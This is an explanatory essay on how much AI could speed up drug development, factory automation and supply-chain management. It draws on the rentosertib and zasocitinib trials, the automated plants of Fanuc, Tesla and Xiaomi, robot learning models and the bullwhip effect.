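Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* summarises the phase 2a trial, whose results the company published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to four groups for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the placebo. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

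| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml (+10.9 to +185.9) |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml (−116.1 to +75.6) |

The other two groups, also of 18 patients each, took 30 mg, one group once a day and the other twice a day. About half of all the patients were also taking one of the older drugs.

A gain of 98 ml is encouraging in a disease where patients normally lose lung capacity, and *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest difference that matters to patients at about 80 ml. But the intervals are wide, so each average could be far from the true value. The gap between the two groups is about 119 ml, and combining their intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 ml. A useless drug would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in fifteen. Insilico also tested three doses, which made it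 more likely that at least one would look good by chance.

Lung capacity is hard to measure consistently, too. In two patients, the two readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 ml, about six times the average gain. Insilico therefore also analysed the results without those two patients.

Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, and few were serious. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium. Patients may take the pill for the rest of their lives, so twelve weeks is a short time to look for harm.

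Phase 3 trials test whether the benefit is real in a larger group of patients, and regulators usually base their decision on them. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a phase 3 trial at 47 Chinese centres. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks and compare how fast they lose lung capacity on the drug and on a placebo. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Xu says that approval will take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions".

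### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the AI label

Another drug, zasocitinib, may well reach the market first. It is a pill for the skin disease psoriasis and is under priority review at the FDA, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. European regulators are reviewing it too. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, says that in its two main phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on the placebo.

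The press often calls zasocitinib AI-designed, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Scientists at Nimbus Therapeutics identified the drug in 2020, combining machine learning with simulations of the physics of binding to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, says he wouldn't call it the "first AI-approved drug", AIAIAI.FYI reports.

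AI didn't choose the target either. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, says human genetics pointed to the protein, TYK2, and machine learning helped "polish" the molecule. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had been working on TYK2 for a decade when the FDA approved Sotyktu, a rival's drug that blocks the same protein.

The label fits rentosertib better, since AI programs produced both its target and its molecule. But zasocitinib is less risky, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients. Improving a molecule for a proven target avoids the risk that makes most drugs fail, which is that acting on the target won't help patients. In a direct comparison, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu.

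### AI-designed candidates that failed

DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials. Exscientia and Sumitomo designed it in under a year, but Sumitomo dropped it after phase 1. BenevolentAI used AI to find targets for an eczema cream, which was safe but no better than a placebo in phase 2a. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial.

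The most relevant warning for rentosertib is probably REC-994, an existing compound that Recursion matched to a disease of the brain's blood vessels with the help of AI. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, brain scans after a year suggested that the highest dose might be working. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion stopped developing the drug in 2025.

Most conventional drug candidates fail too, so these failures don't show that AI makes worse drugs. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, of which 21 had succeeded, a better rate than usual. Of the 10 that had completed phase 2, 4 had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. This pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but so far no better than people at choosing which proteins to target, though ten phase 2 results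 are too few to be sure.

### How little time faster discovery saves

Insilico's published dates make it possible to estimate how long each stage of rentosertib's development takes. The review time is an assumption, and the times for the earlier stages are approximate.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 1.5 |
| Safety tests in animals and preparation for human trials | 1.0 |
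| Phase 1 and preparation for phase 2a | 1.5 |
| Phase 2a | 1.2 |
| Preparation for phase 3 | 2.1 |
| Phase 3 | 3.1 |
| Review by the regulator | 1.0 |
| Total | 11.4 |

If a superintelligence had completed the first stage instantly, the project would still take 9.9 years, making it only 1.15 times as fast. Discovery usually takes three to five years, and Insilico has already cut more time from it than is left to cut.

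Little of the remaining decade is spent waiting for the drug to act. Neither efficacy trial gives any patient the drug for more than a year. More than two years passed between the last patient's final visit in phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3, and much of phase 3 will be spent recruiting patients. The next table adds improvements one at a time.

| What changes | Years in total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
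| Discovery takes no time | 9.9 | 1.15 |
| Phase 3 also starts as soon as phase 2a ends | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| Every patient also joins on the first day of the trial | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| The regulator also decides in about two months | 4.1 | 2.8 |

A superintelligence could help with the second row by preparing phase 3 while phase 2a was still running. A company would do this only if it trusted the drug enough to risk the money, as with building a battery factory before the durability tests are over. The third row is an ideal that no real trial will reach. Insilico's 22 sites took nine months to enrol 71 patients for phase 2a. At the same rate per site, the 47 centres in phase 3 would need 19 months to enrol 320.

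### Why a stronger drug needs a smaller trial

The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on how well the drug works. Statisticians measure the effect, d, in standard deviations, which compares the average benefit with how much patients differ from one another anyway. A common rule of thumb then gives the number of patients in each group:

n = 16/d²

The 16 comes from the conventions that a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the drug works and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. To satisfy both, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between two groups, which is √(2/n) standard deviations. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d², or roughly 16/d².

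A trial of a weak drug with an effect of 0.2 therefore needs 400 patients in each of its two groups, while a trial of a drug with an effect of 0.5 needs only 64 in each. At Insilico's rate of enrolment, 47 centres would take nearly four years to recruit the 800 patients for the first trial, but less than eight months to recruit the 128 for the second.

Trials in lung fibrosis fit the rule quite well. AJMC (2025) reports that a phase 3 trial of another drug, nerandomilast, enrolled 1,177 patients in three groups of about 390, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If Insilico splits its 320 patients evenly, it can reliably detect an effect of about 0.32. The gap in phase 2a was about 0.65, so Insilico could still detect a true effect half as large. That seems wise, because companies continue with drugs whose early results look good, and some of those results will have been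 lucky.

But a drug also has to be tested for side effects, and being more effective doesn't make that easier. Zasocitinib's advantage over a placebo is so large that a trial with fewer than a dozen patients per group would probably have detected it. Takeda's application still uses data from nearly 3,000 patients, which also show how long the benefit lasts and how safe the pill is.

### Picking drugs that are more likely to work

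Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve about 12% of candidates, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried in October 2026. If 36% succeeded instead, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield three times as many treatments, even if every trial took as long as it does today. Companies would need more money for phase 3, because fewer candidates would drop out before it, but each approved drug would cost less to develop.

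Tripling the rate would be hard. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3. If the other pass rates stayed the same, every drug would have to pass phase 2 for approvals to triple. These figures also imply that only about 6% of drugs pass all three phases, so the 12% may be optimistic, although phase 3 success is above half in other surveys.

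Researchers at Stanford University searched the records of past trials for signs that a drug will succeed. They built what they call a virtual biotech, a team of AI agents that catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. Their results appeared in *Science* in September 2026. Business Today reports that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% fewer adverse events if their target was concentrated in one type of cell and if the gene for it behaved like an on-off switch instead of a dimmer.

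If choosing such targets caused the whole difference, a company could raise its success rate from 12% to about 18%, a valuable gain but well short of 36%. The difference may also have other causes, because the agents found a pattern in old trials. Nobody has yet used that pattern to choose new drugs and counted how many succeed.

The Stanford agents also proposed a lung cancer drug, using only information from before January 2025. An antibody would carry a poison to cells with a protein called B7-H3. Several companies were already testing drugs of this kind against B7-H3 in lung cancer patients before 2025, so the proposal was sensible but hardly shows that the agents can see what the industry has missed. The team still considers the proposal independently validated, because a drug company arrived at the same broad strategy in August 2025, with a drug that the FDA then designated a breakthrough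 therapy. The team plans to test other proposed targets in the laboratory, which should be more informative.

### Simulated trials

Other companies try to predict the outcomes of trials. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients who match a trial's entry criteria and models how the drug would affect them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters forecasts for several well-known trials whose results nobody yet knew. By October it had been right about five of six. It correctly predicted, for instance, that Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran would disappoint. Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug to reach $5 billion in annual sales, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed.

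Forecasts made in advance are much better evidence than explanations made afterwards, but there were only six. Four of the six drugs failed or showed only a weak benefit, so predicting failure every time would have been right four times. BioinvestGPT was wrong only about pelacarsen, which lowers the level of a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. The company had predicted success, but the drug didn't prevent heart attacks or strokes. BioinvestGPT's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, said that the model had "got the mechanism wrong" by ignoring inherited differences in the size of the particle.

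An imperfect forecaster could still be useful. Suppose one really were right five times out of six, for good and bad drugs alike. Among 100 candidates, 12 of which would win approval, it would select 10 of the good ones and about 15 of the 88 bad ones. A company that tested only those 25 would succeed about 40% of the time, more than three times the present rate, though it would miss two good drugs. To fill 100 places in trials, the company would need about 400 candidates, and cheap, fast discovery could supply the extra 300.

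It is uncertain whether any system can forecast this well. The industry's present rate already reflects the judgement of experts who thought each drug promising enough to test. A program that learns from past trials may also underestimate a new drug's chances against diseases for which nearly every earlier drug has failed. Diana Gallagher of the drug company Biogen makes this point about lupus, for which regulators have approved only two biologic drugs. BioinvestGPT predicts that Biogen's lupus drug will fail two phase 3 trials, and that zasocitinib will fail in two bowel diseases. Plump, who has "immense confidence" in how zasocitinib works, doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

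### The compressed 21st century

Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects this progress to reliably prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, end most cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan.

He doesn't assume that trials will disappear. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit and regulators face difficult trade-offs. The rule for sample sizes supports him, since trials of drugs with large effects need far fewer patients. Regulators are also usually quicker to approve such drugs.

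The Covid-19 vaccines are his best example. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that December. Pfizer's vaccine trial had more than 43,000 participants but produced a clear result in under four months, because 162 people fell ill on the placebo and only 8 on the vaccine. If a treatment took about a year to develop and test, and each disease needed only a few attempts, companies could work on thousands of diseases at once and transform medicine within a decade. This would require AI to make drugs as good as those vaccines, without needing patients to respond any faster.

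Sceptics first reply that nobody understands human biology well enough to design such drugs. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report on a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". AI-derived drugs still fail in phase 2 for the same reason as other drugs. Data on cells are often sparse and nearly always messy, and the science writer Derek Lowe doubts that anyone knows how to clean them up, or even whether that is possible. Autonomous laboratories could produce better data on cells, but some data can only come from patients. The first generation of AI-designed drugs might therefore have to go through slow trials to provide the knowledge needed for a better second generation.

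Follow-up time also varies a lot. The vaccine trials were quick because infections were common and the vaccine worked within weeks. Psoriasis drugs show their effect in 16 weeks, whereas the phase 3 trial in lung fibrosis needs a year. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia might have to follow healthy people for many years before enough of those on the placebo became ill. Testing whether a treatment doubles the human lifespan would take longer than the compressed century.

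Recruitment is another obstacle. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, fears that companies will use AI for statistics and paperwork, but not for opening hundreds or thousands of trial sites and enrolling patients. A superintelligence might do that work much better than he expects, for example by searching medical records for suitable patients, but it would still be limited by the number of patients. If a disease affects 500 people worldwide, companies can run only a few trials at a time, however many promising drugs they have. The Covid-19 trials also had unusual help from governments, which paid for factories before the results were in, and from the tens of thousands of people who volunteered during an emergency.

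Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in ten years therefore looks much more plausible for some diseases than for others. If a treatment takes a year to test, scientists could learn from about ten rounds of trials in a decade. In lung fibrosis, even the fastest timeline in the table above would leave time for only two complete projects, one after the other. If researchers needed the results of the first project to design the second drug, meeting the forecast would require them to learn an enormous amount from very few attempts.

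### What regulators can speed up

Regulators have several ways to move faster. Priority review, which zasocitinib has, cuts the FDA's target for deciding on a new drug from ten months to six after it accepts the application. In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies decisions within one to two months, and China introduced a 30-working-day review for some applications to start trials. Rentosertib has "orphan" status in the United States, which gives companies financial incentives to treat rare diseases. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the drug also has a Chinese designation for innovative therapies. Around the start of October 2026, US health regulators announced further measures to speed up trials, and an official told Reuters that the measures could open a path for predictive AI in drug development.

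If the regulator approved rentosertib on the day the phase 3 results arrived, the eleven-year project would be only about a year shorter. Regulators affect the project's length much more through the evidence they demand, because that determines how many patients a company has to recruit and how long it has to follow them.

Regulators could save years by accepting a surrogate, an early sign that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The FDA already approves some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, which often happens long before anyone can tell whether patients live longer. In Insilico's phase 2a trial, the level of a protein involved in scarring fell most in patients whose lungs improved, so a blood test for that protein might one day replace part of a year-long trial. The company also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six measures, though nobody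 knows whether this means they will live longer.

Pelacarsen shows the danger of approving drugs based on surrogates. It lowered the blood particle it was meant to lower, and if that had been enough for approval, people would now be taking a drug that doesn't prevent heart attacks. A superintelligence might find more reliable surrogates, but proving them reliable would require at least some trials long enough to measure the real outcome.

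Regulators can also approve a drug on early evidence and require the company to confirm the benefit later. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A larger trial had found no benefit by 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

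## Running a factory without workers: Fanuc, Tesla and Xiaomi

A few factories already run some areas for hours or days with nobody on the floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc machines parts this way at night and at weekends. But Tesla tried to automate the assembly of a car in 2017 and had to bring people back within about a year. A phone factory that Xiaomi promoted as a "dark factory" still has about 220 workers.

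Highly automated factories still need people mainly because machines handle surprises badly, and many things can go wrong on a long production line. Better control software could take over much of the work of dealing with these problems. Engineers disagree about whether today's robot hands and sensors are good enough to do the rest.

### What the control system does

Software has run the routine work of factories for decades. It usually comes in layers, roughly like this:

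| Layer | What it controls | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine controller | The motors, valves and heaters of one machine | Many times a second |
| Line control | Conveyors, and the handover of parts between machines | About every second |
| Production management | Which product each machine makes, with which settings, and the test records | Every few minutes |
| Scheduling | Orders, materials, shifts and maintenance | Every few hours or days |

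Xiaomi's system covers most of these layers. For example, the software adjusts the pump's pressure when the weather changes how thick the glue is, according to *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026). *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) adds that the software reorders materials automatically and balances the line, dividing the work so that no station holds up the others. If one station needs eight seconds and the others need six, the line makes a phone every eight seconds.

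People do most of the work that programmers couldn't specify in advance. They change the tools and grippers and adjust the programs when a plant switches to another product. They also repair broken machines and work out what happened when a part jams in a new way.

Soft parts are hard for robots to handle even when everything goes to plan. A metal bracket keeps the same shape, but a cable can lie in countless shapes and moves when a robot touches it. News On Japan's *Yazaki Opens Physical AI Research Hub* reports that the car-parts maker Yazaki still relies heavily on manual labour for this reason.

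### Fanuc: robots that machine parts overnight

Fanuc is the standard example of "lights-out" manufacturing, in which a plant runs without people and so doesn't need lighting. A Fanuc vice president told Design World that the company turns off the heating and air conditioning too. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), by the American trade association AMT, says that Fanuc has worked this way since 2001, building about 50 robots a day and running for up to 30 days unsupervised.

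The figure of 50 robots is probably long out of date. Fanuc made its 750,000th robot in 2021 and its millionth in 2023, an average of more than 300 a day.

Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* claims long unmanned hours, "including nights and weekends", only for the factories that machine metal parts. In other buildings, people and robots work together to assemble heavy parts and spindles, the rotating shafts that hold cutting tools. Fanuc employs roughly 10,000 people worldwide, many of them in research, sales and service, but doesn't say how many work in each factory. The 30 days therefore probably apply to certain processes, not the whole route from raw metal to finished robot.

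Machining suits unattended work because the parts are rigid and each one keeps a machine busy for a while. A robot only has to load and unload the machine. If each part takes half an hour to cut, a shelf of 32 blanks lasts 16 hours. Fanuc's software monitors the machine for small losses of accuracy, which can be a sign that a tool is wearing out.

Fanuc has also been automating more of the work around the machines. At a machining factory that opened in 2024, it automated some of the set-up, including changing the jaws that grip a part in a lathe. In one building of its sheet-metal factory, robots do all the cutting, bending, welding and painting of cabinets for robot controllers, according to Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. Manufacturers with end-to-end automation are the exception, according to Machine Design's *Barely There*, and AMT considers running some processes without workers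 more realistic for most companies than running a whole factory that way.

### Tesla: the robot that couldn't pick up fluff

Carmakers have long used robots to weld and paint car bodies, but they leave most of the final assembly to people because it involves fitting wires, carpets, seats and trim into a cramped space. Tesla planned to use robots for final assembly of its Model 3 and expected costs to fall, but they rose, according to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*. Less than a year earlier, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had boasted that its robots would give it an advantage over established carmakers, Business Standard reported.

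Tesla missed its target of 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter of 2018, SupplyChainBrain reports. It had originally intended to make 5,000 a week but made closer to 2,000, according to Live Science. Musk told CBS that the robots had slowed production and that Tesla had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" (quoted in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database). *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that he called the excessive automation his own mistake and brought people back.

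One robot placed fibreglass mats on battery packs so badly that it held up production, and Tesla took it off the line. Musk later said in an interview that the company eventually dropped the mats too. The battery team thought the mats were for noise reduction, the noise team thought they were for fire safety, and recordings made with and without them sounded the same.

At the end of June 2018, Tesla finally made just over 5,000 Model 3s in a week, partly by adding a much more manual assembly line in a large tent. About 10,000 people worked at the plant, which also made two other models.

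Musk's admission is good evidence because it contradicted his own earlier claims. It doesn't show how much of the delay came from automation, since Tesla also had trouble making batteries at another factory. Robots in 2018 mostly followed fixed programs, so the case is weaker evidence about robots that use vision to guide their movements.

### Xiaomi: a dark factory with the lights on

Xiaomi opened its phone factory in Changping, on the edge of Beijing, in 2024. The plant cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) and has 11 phone production lines, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*. All About Industries reports that the company at first often called it a dark factory. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said in a video described by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated".

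A reporter who visited in 2026 found bright, white halls. Zhakiyanova (2026) writes in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* that about 220 workers oversee a 310-metre production line, inspect phones and step in when something goes wrong. Huy Duc adds that people load components into the machines that make circuit boards and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. People also still do the maintenance, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*.

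Xiaomi's claims about the plant's output are inconsistent. Its early marketing promised a phone every second, or over 31 million a year. The company now says the plant makes one every six seconds and can make 10 million a year. But one every six seconds is only 5.3 million a year, even if the plant never stops. As SlashGear points out, 10 million would require one about every three seconds. Perhaps the six-second figure describes current production and the 10 million figure describes full capacity.

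Xiaomi also says the plant is 81% automated, but doesn't explain whether that means 81% of the steps, the machines or the working time. The number of workers is more informative. If all 220 work at the same time and the plant makes 600 phones an hour, each phone takes 22 minutes of human work. If they are spread over three shifts, each phone takes about seven minutes.

Even 22 minutes of labour adds little to the price of an expensive phone. If a worker costs Xiaomi $7 an hour, that comes to about $2.60 a phone, so the company has little reason to pay for a robot that is hard to develop just to replace the last few workers.

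### Why a long line needs very reliable steps

Suppose a product needs 100 steps in sequence, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If making a product took 100 steps, each step succeeded 99% of the time and nobody corrected any mistakes, only 37% of the products would come out right. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, 90% would, and at 99.99%, 99% would. Chiang reports that 99% of Xiaomi's phones pass, according to the company. Under the same assumptions, reaching that rate would require each step to fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

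Failures can also stop the line. At 600 phones an hour and 100 steps per phone, the machines perform 60,000 steps an hour. If 99.9% of steps succeeded, one would fail every minute on average. A slower plant making 50 robots a day, also in 100 steps each, would still have about 15 failures in 30 days at a 99.99% success rate, and any of them might need a person.

The simplest way for a factory to get around this arithmetic is to retry failed steps. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that the Japanese company Yaskawa raised the success rate of its screw-fastening robots from 99% to over 99.9% by having them retry automatically. A second attempt is often less likely to work than the first, because a damaged screw will probably fail again. If both were equally likely to work, one retry would be enough to reach 99.99%.

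Inspection keeps faulty products from reaching customers. If 10% of products are faulty and inspection catches 95% of those, only about 0.5% of the products that leave the plant are faulty. Checking after each step costs more, but it avoids further work on products that are already faulty.

Buffers are stores of half-finished products between machines. Without them, one stopped machine halts the whole line. If 20 machines each work 98% of the time and stop independently, all of them are working only 67% of the time. With very large buffers, the line could run close to 98% of the time. A buffer of 50 phones covers a five-minute stoppage if the next machine takes one every six seconds. But buffers take up space and can fill with faulty parts before anyone notices the fault.

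Machines can do some of their own repairs too. Many machine tools hold spare cutters and swap one in when the current cutter wears out, but a person usually has to fix a broken motor or a torn cable.

### How a robot turns pictures into movement

A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. A vision-language-action model works out the path from camera images and an instruction such as "put the green connector in the box". It repeats a short cycle:

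1. The model converts the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into numbers.
2. A neural network trained on pictures and text, mostly from the internet, relates the words to what the cameras show.
3. The network produces a short movement, often lasting a second or less, as a series of positions for each joint and the gripper.
4. The motor controllers carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle begins again.

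Google's RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 levels and predicted the right level much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Many newer models start with a random movement and refine it step by step, as MatterGen does with atoms. Because the robot checks the result of each movement, it can detect a dropped object and pick it up again.

Such a model can learn from internet data what a connector looks like, but not how to move a particular arm. Developers mostly teach it that using recordings of people controlling robots remotely. Google took 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots for RT-2's predecessor. If each lasted half a minute, that is about 1,100 hours, or just over half a year of full-time work for one person. Developers have collected much more since then, and the cost isn't prohibitive. A thousand operators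 could record about two million hours in a year.

Data on touch are scarcer. A video of someone plugging in a connector doesn't show how hard they pushed or how the click felt, and the hand often hides the connector as it goes in. Robots also have different touch sensors, if they have any, so recordings from one may be of little use to another. Simulation helps less here than with rigid objects, because friction and bending cables are hard to model accurately. Yazaki is trying to collect some of the missing data by having skilled workers wear armbands that record their muscle activity.

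Recordings of rare faults are also hard to collect. If a certain jam happens once a year in each factory, even two million hours of recordings might contain only a few hundred examples, unless the developers cause the jam on purpose.

### Robots in paid factory work

Nearly all of the published results come from the companies that make or use the robots.

| Robot | Task | Reported success | Reported speed |
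|---|---|---|---|
| Arms with Gemini Robotics 2.5, at Mercedes-Benz | Sorting metal brackets | 96% | Not disclosed |
| Yaskawa's AI robots | Fastening screws | Over 99.9%, with retries | Not disclosed |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL | Plugging in connectors to test batteries | Over 99% | About that of a skilled worker |
| UBTech's humanoids | Stacking boxes, checking quality | Not disclosed | 30% to 50% of a person's |
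| Figure's humanoid, at BMW | Placing sheet metal for welding | Target of over 99% | Target of 84 seconds per cycle |

The BMW trial, which ended in 2025, is one of the best documented. Figure says that in 11 months its robots worked for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and helped build 30,000 cars. That is an average of one set of three parts every 150 seconds, much slower than the target, though the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the rest of the line.

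None of these companies seems to have published how many hours its robots work between human interventions, which matters more to a factory than how impressive the robots look. The success rates allow a rough estimate. A robot that handles one part every ten seconds will fail about every four minutes if it succeeds 96% of the time, and about every 2.8 hours if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after two robots in the first case and about 80 in the second.

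Orders are growing anyway. Fanuc America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* (2026) says that Fanuc has shipped more than 1,000 robots for uses involving this kind of AI, but it doesn't say how well they work.

### What a superintelligence could do with today's machines

A superintelligence could write the programs for a new production line much faster than engineers do. AI already helps with this. Fanuc America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) describes software that turns spoken instructions into robot code and simulations that let manufacturers test an entire line before building it. Cheaper programming would make robots worthwhile for products that factories make in small numbers.

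Better planning can shorten physical work too. Around 1970, the engineer Shigeo Shingo helped Toyota cut the time to change the tools in a large press from four hours to three minutes, largely by preparing everything while the press was still running. A superintelligence could look for similar savings in every machine. It could also check whether a product needs an awkward part at all, as Tesla eventually did with its mats, or replace a floppy cable with a rigid connector that a robot can handle easily.

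Better control alone can raise an existing line's output only so far. If a line runs 67% of the time, removing every stoppage makes it 1.5 times as productive. Further gains require making the machines faster or buying more of them, and cutting metal and letting glue set still take time.

Waiting is less of a problem in a factory than in a laboratory, because the next product doesn't depend on the result of the last one. Xiaomi tests its phones in chambers that each hold over 2,400 phones, or four hours of output. If the test took a full day, six chambers could keep up with the line.

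### Is the obstacle control or hardware?

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that poor control holds robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder reasons that if skilled people can do this work with such simple tools, an AI as capable as a person could too. The robot wouldn't need humanlike hands, because a factory could mount the tools directly on its arm.

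These examples show that simple hardware can do a surprising range of work, but they don't show that it can work quickly. Companies mostly used remote manipulators where a person couldn't go, as Binder acknowledges, and the operators were usually much slower than someone working by hand. Part of that slowness came from poor views and delayed signals, which a better controller on the spot could avoid, and the rest came from the machine itself. A fair test would compare the speed of skilled people remotely controlling today's robots on a real production line with that of ordinary workers.

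People who build robots often worry more about the hardware. Musk said in 2025 that the hand and forearm accounted for most of the engineering difficulty in Tesla's humanoid robot, and Figure found that the forearm failed most often in its robots at BMW. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and he doubts that robots without comparable sensing will learn real dexterity from video. Even a superintelligent AI could not recover a force that the robot never measured, unless it could infer the force from other data, such as how much current the motors draw or how a part bends.

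Complex robots also break down more often. Suppose each joint lasts 10,000 working hours on average. An arm with six joints would run for about 1,670 hours between failures, or ten weeks of nonstop work, while a humanoid with 40 joints would run for 250 hours, or about ten days. A factory with 1,000 such humanoids would average four breakdowns an hour. Robots could in principle repair one another, but reaching into a machine, unplugging cables and loosening a stuck bolt is some of the hardest work to automate.

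Binder is probably right about work with rigid parts in a plant designed for machines, since Fanuc has done a lot of it for 25 years with little intelligence. Hands and sensors seem likely to matter more for cables, cloth and repairs, at least until engineers redesign the products to avoid them. In the meantime, a superintelligence could direct human workers. It might diagnose a fault in seconds and tell a worker with a headset which bolt to undo. A plant like Xiaomi's would then still need people for repairs, but far fewer engineers.

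## Managing a supply chain: from stock orders to AI chips

Even a fully automated factory stops when a part doesn't arrive. Every firm in a supply chain must decide how much to order before it knows how much it will sell, and small misjudgements can grow into large ones further up the chain. In a classroom simulation, AI agents already make these decisions better than student teams, though less consistently than a company would want.

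Better decisions reduce waste and shortages, but they don't make a supplier's machines run faster. In 2026 AI server makers were waiting nearly a year for some parts, and new factories for other parts will take two to four years.

### Why orders swing more than sales

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied a lot, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues explain how it can arise even if everyone behaves sensibly.

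Suppose a shop sells about 100 packs a week. It forecasts sales by averaging the past eight weeks, and each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including packs on the way, up to four weeks of forecast sales, or 400 packs. One week it happens to sell 140. The average rises by 5, so the target rises by 20. The shop orders 140 packs to replace what it sold and another 20 to reach the new target, so its order is 60 above normal even though sales were only 40 above. Eight weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls back to 400, and the shop orders 20 packs fewer than it sold.

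Each chance change in sales therefore affects orders twice, first at 1.5 times its size and later at 0.5 times its size in the other direction. Statisticians measure swings by their variance, for which they square these numbers and add them, so the variance of orders is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of sales. In general, if the shop averages p past weeks and L is the lead time,

variance of orders / variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

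This is a minimum, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock to recent swings will order even more erratically. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* specifies that L includes the week between one order and the next, so an L of 4 means that deliveries take three weeks.

If the wholesaler sees only the shop's orders and uses the same forecasting method, its own orders vary at least 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much as sales. If the shop shares its sales data, the wholesaler can forecast from those instead. The formula then uses the combined lead time of 8 and gives 5. The table shows the results for longer chains and longer averages.

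| How the firms forecast | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 8-week average of the orders they receive | 6.25 | 39 |
| 8-week average of shared sales data | 5 | 13 |
| 52-week average of the orders they receive | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| 52-week average of shared sales data | 1.36 | 1.80 |

Sharing data helps a lot in a long chain where forecasts change a lot, but hardly at all once everyone averages a whole year of data. A planner who knew that average sales would never change could leave the stock target alone, and orders would then match sales exactly. But the formula assumes that the average is constant, and a shop that averages a whole year of sales will be slow to notice when a product has gone out of fashion. A superintelligence could probably do better than any simple average by working out why sales had risen, such as a rival shop closing.

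The lead time would remain. If weekly sales doubled without warning and the shop had no spare stock, it would be 100 packs short every week until the first larger delivery arrived. With a lead time of a year, someone would have to predict the change a year ahead.

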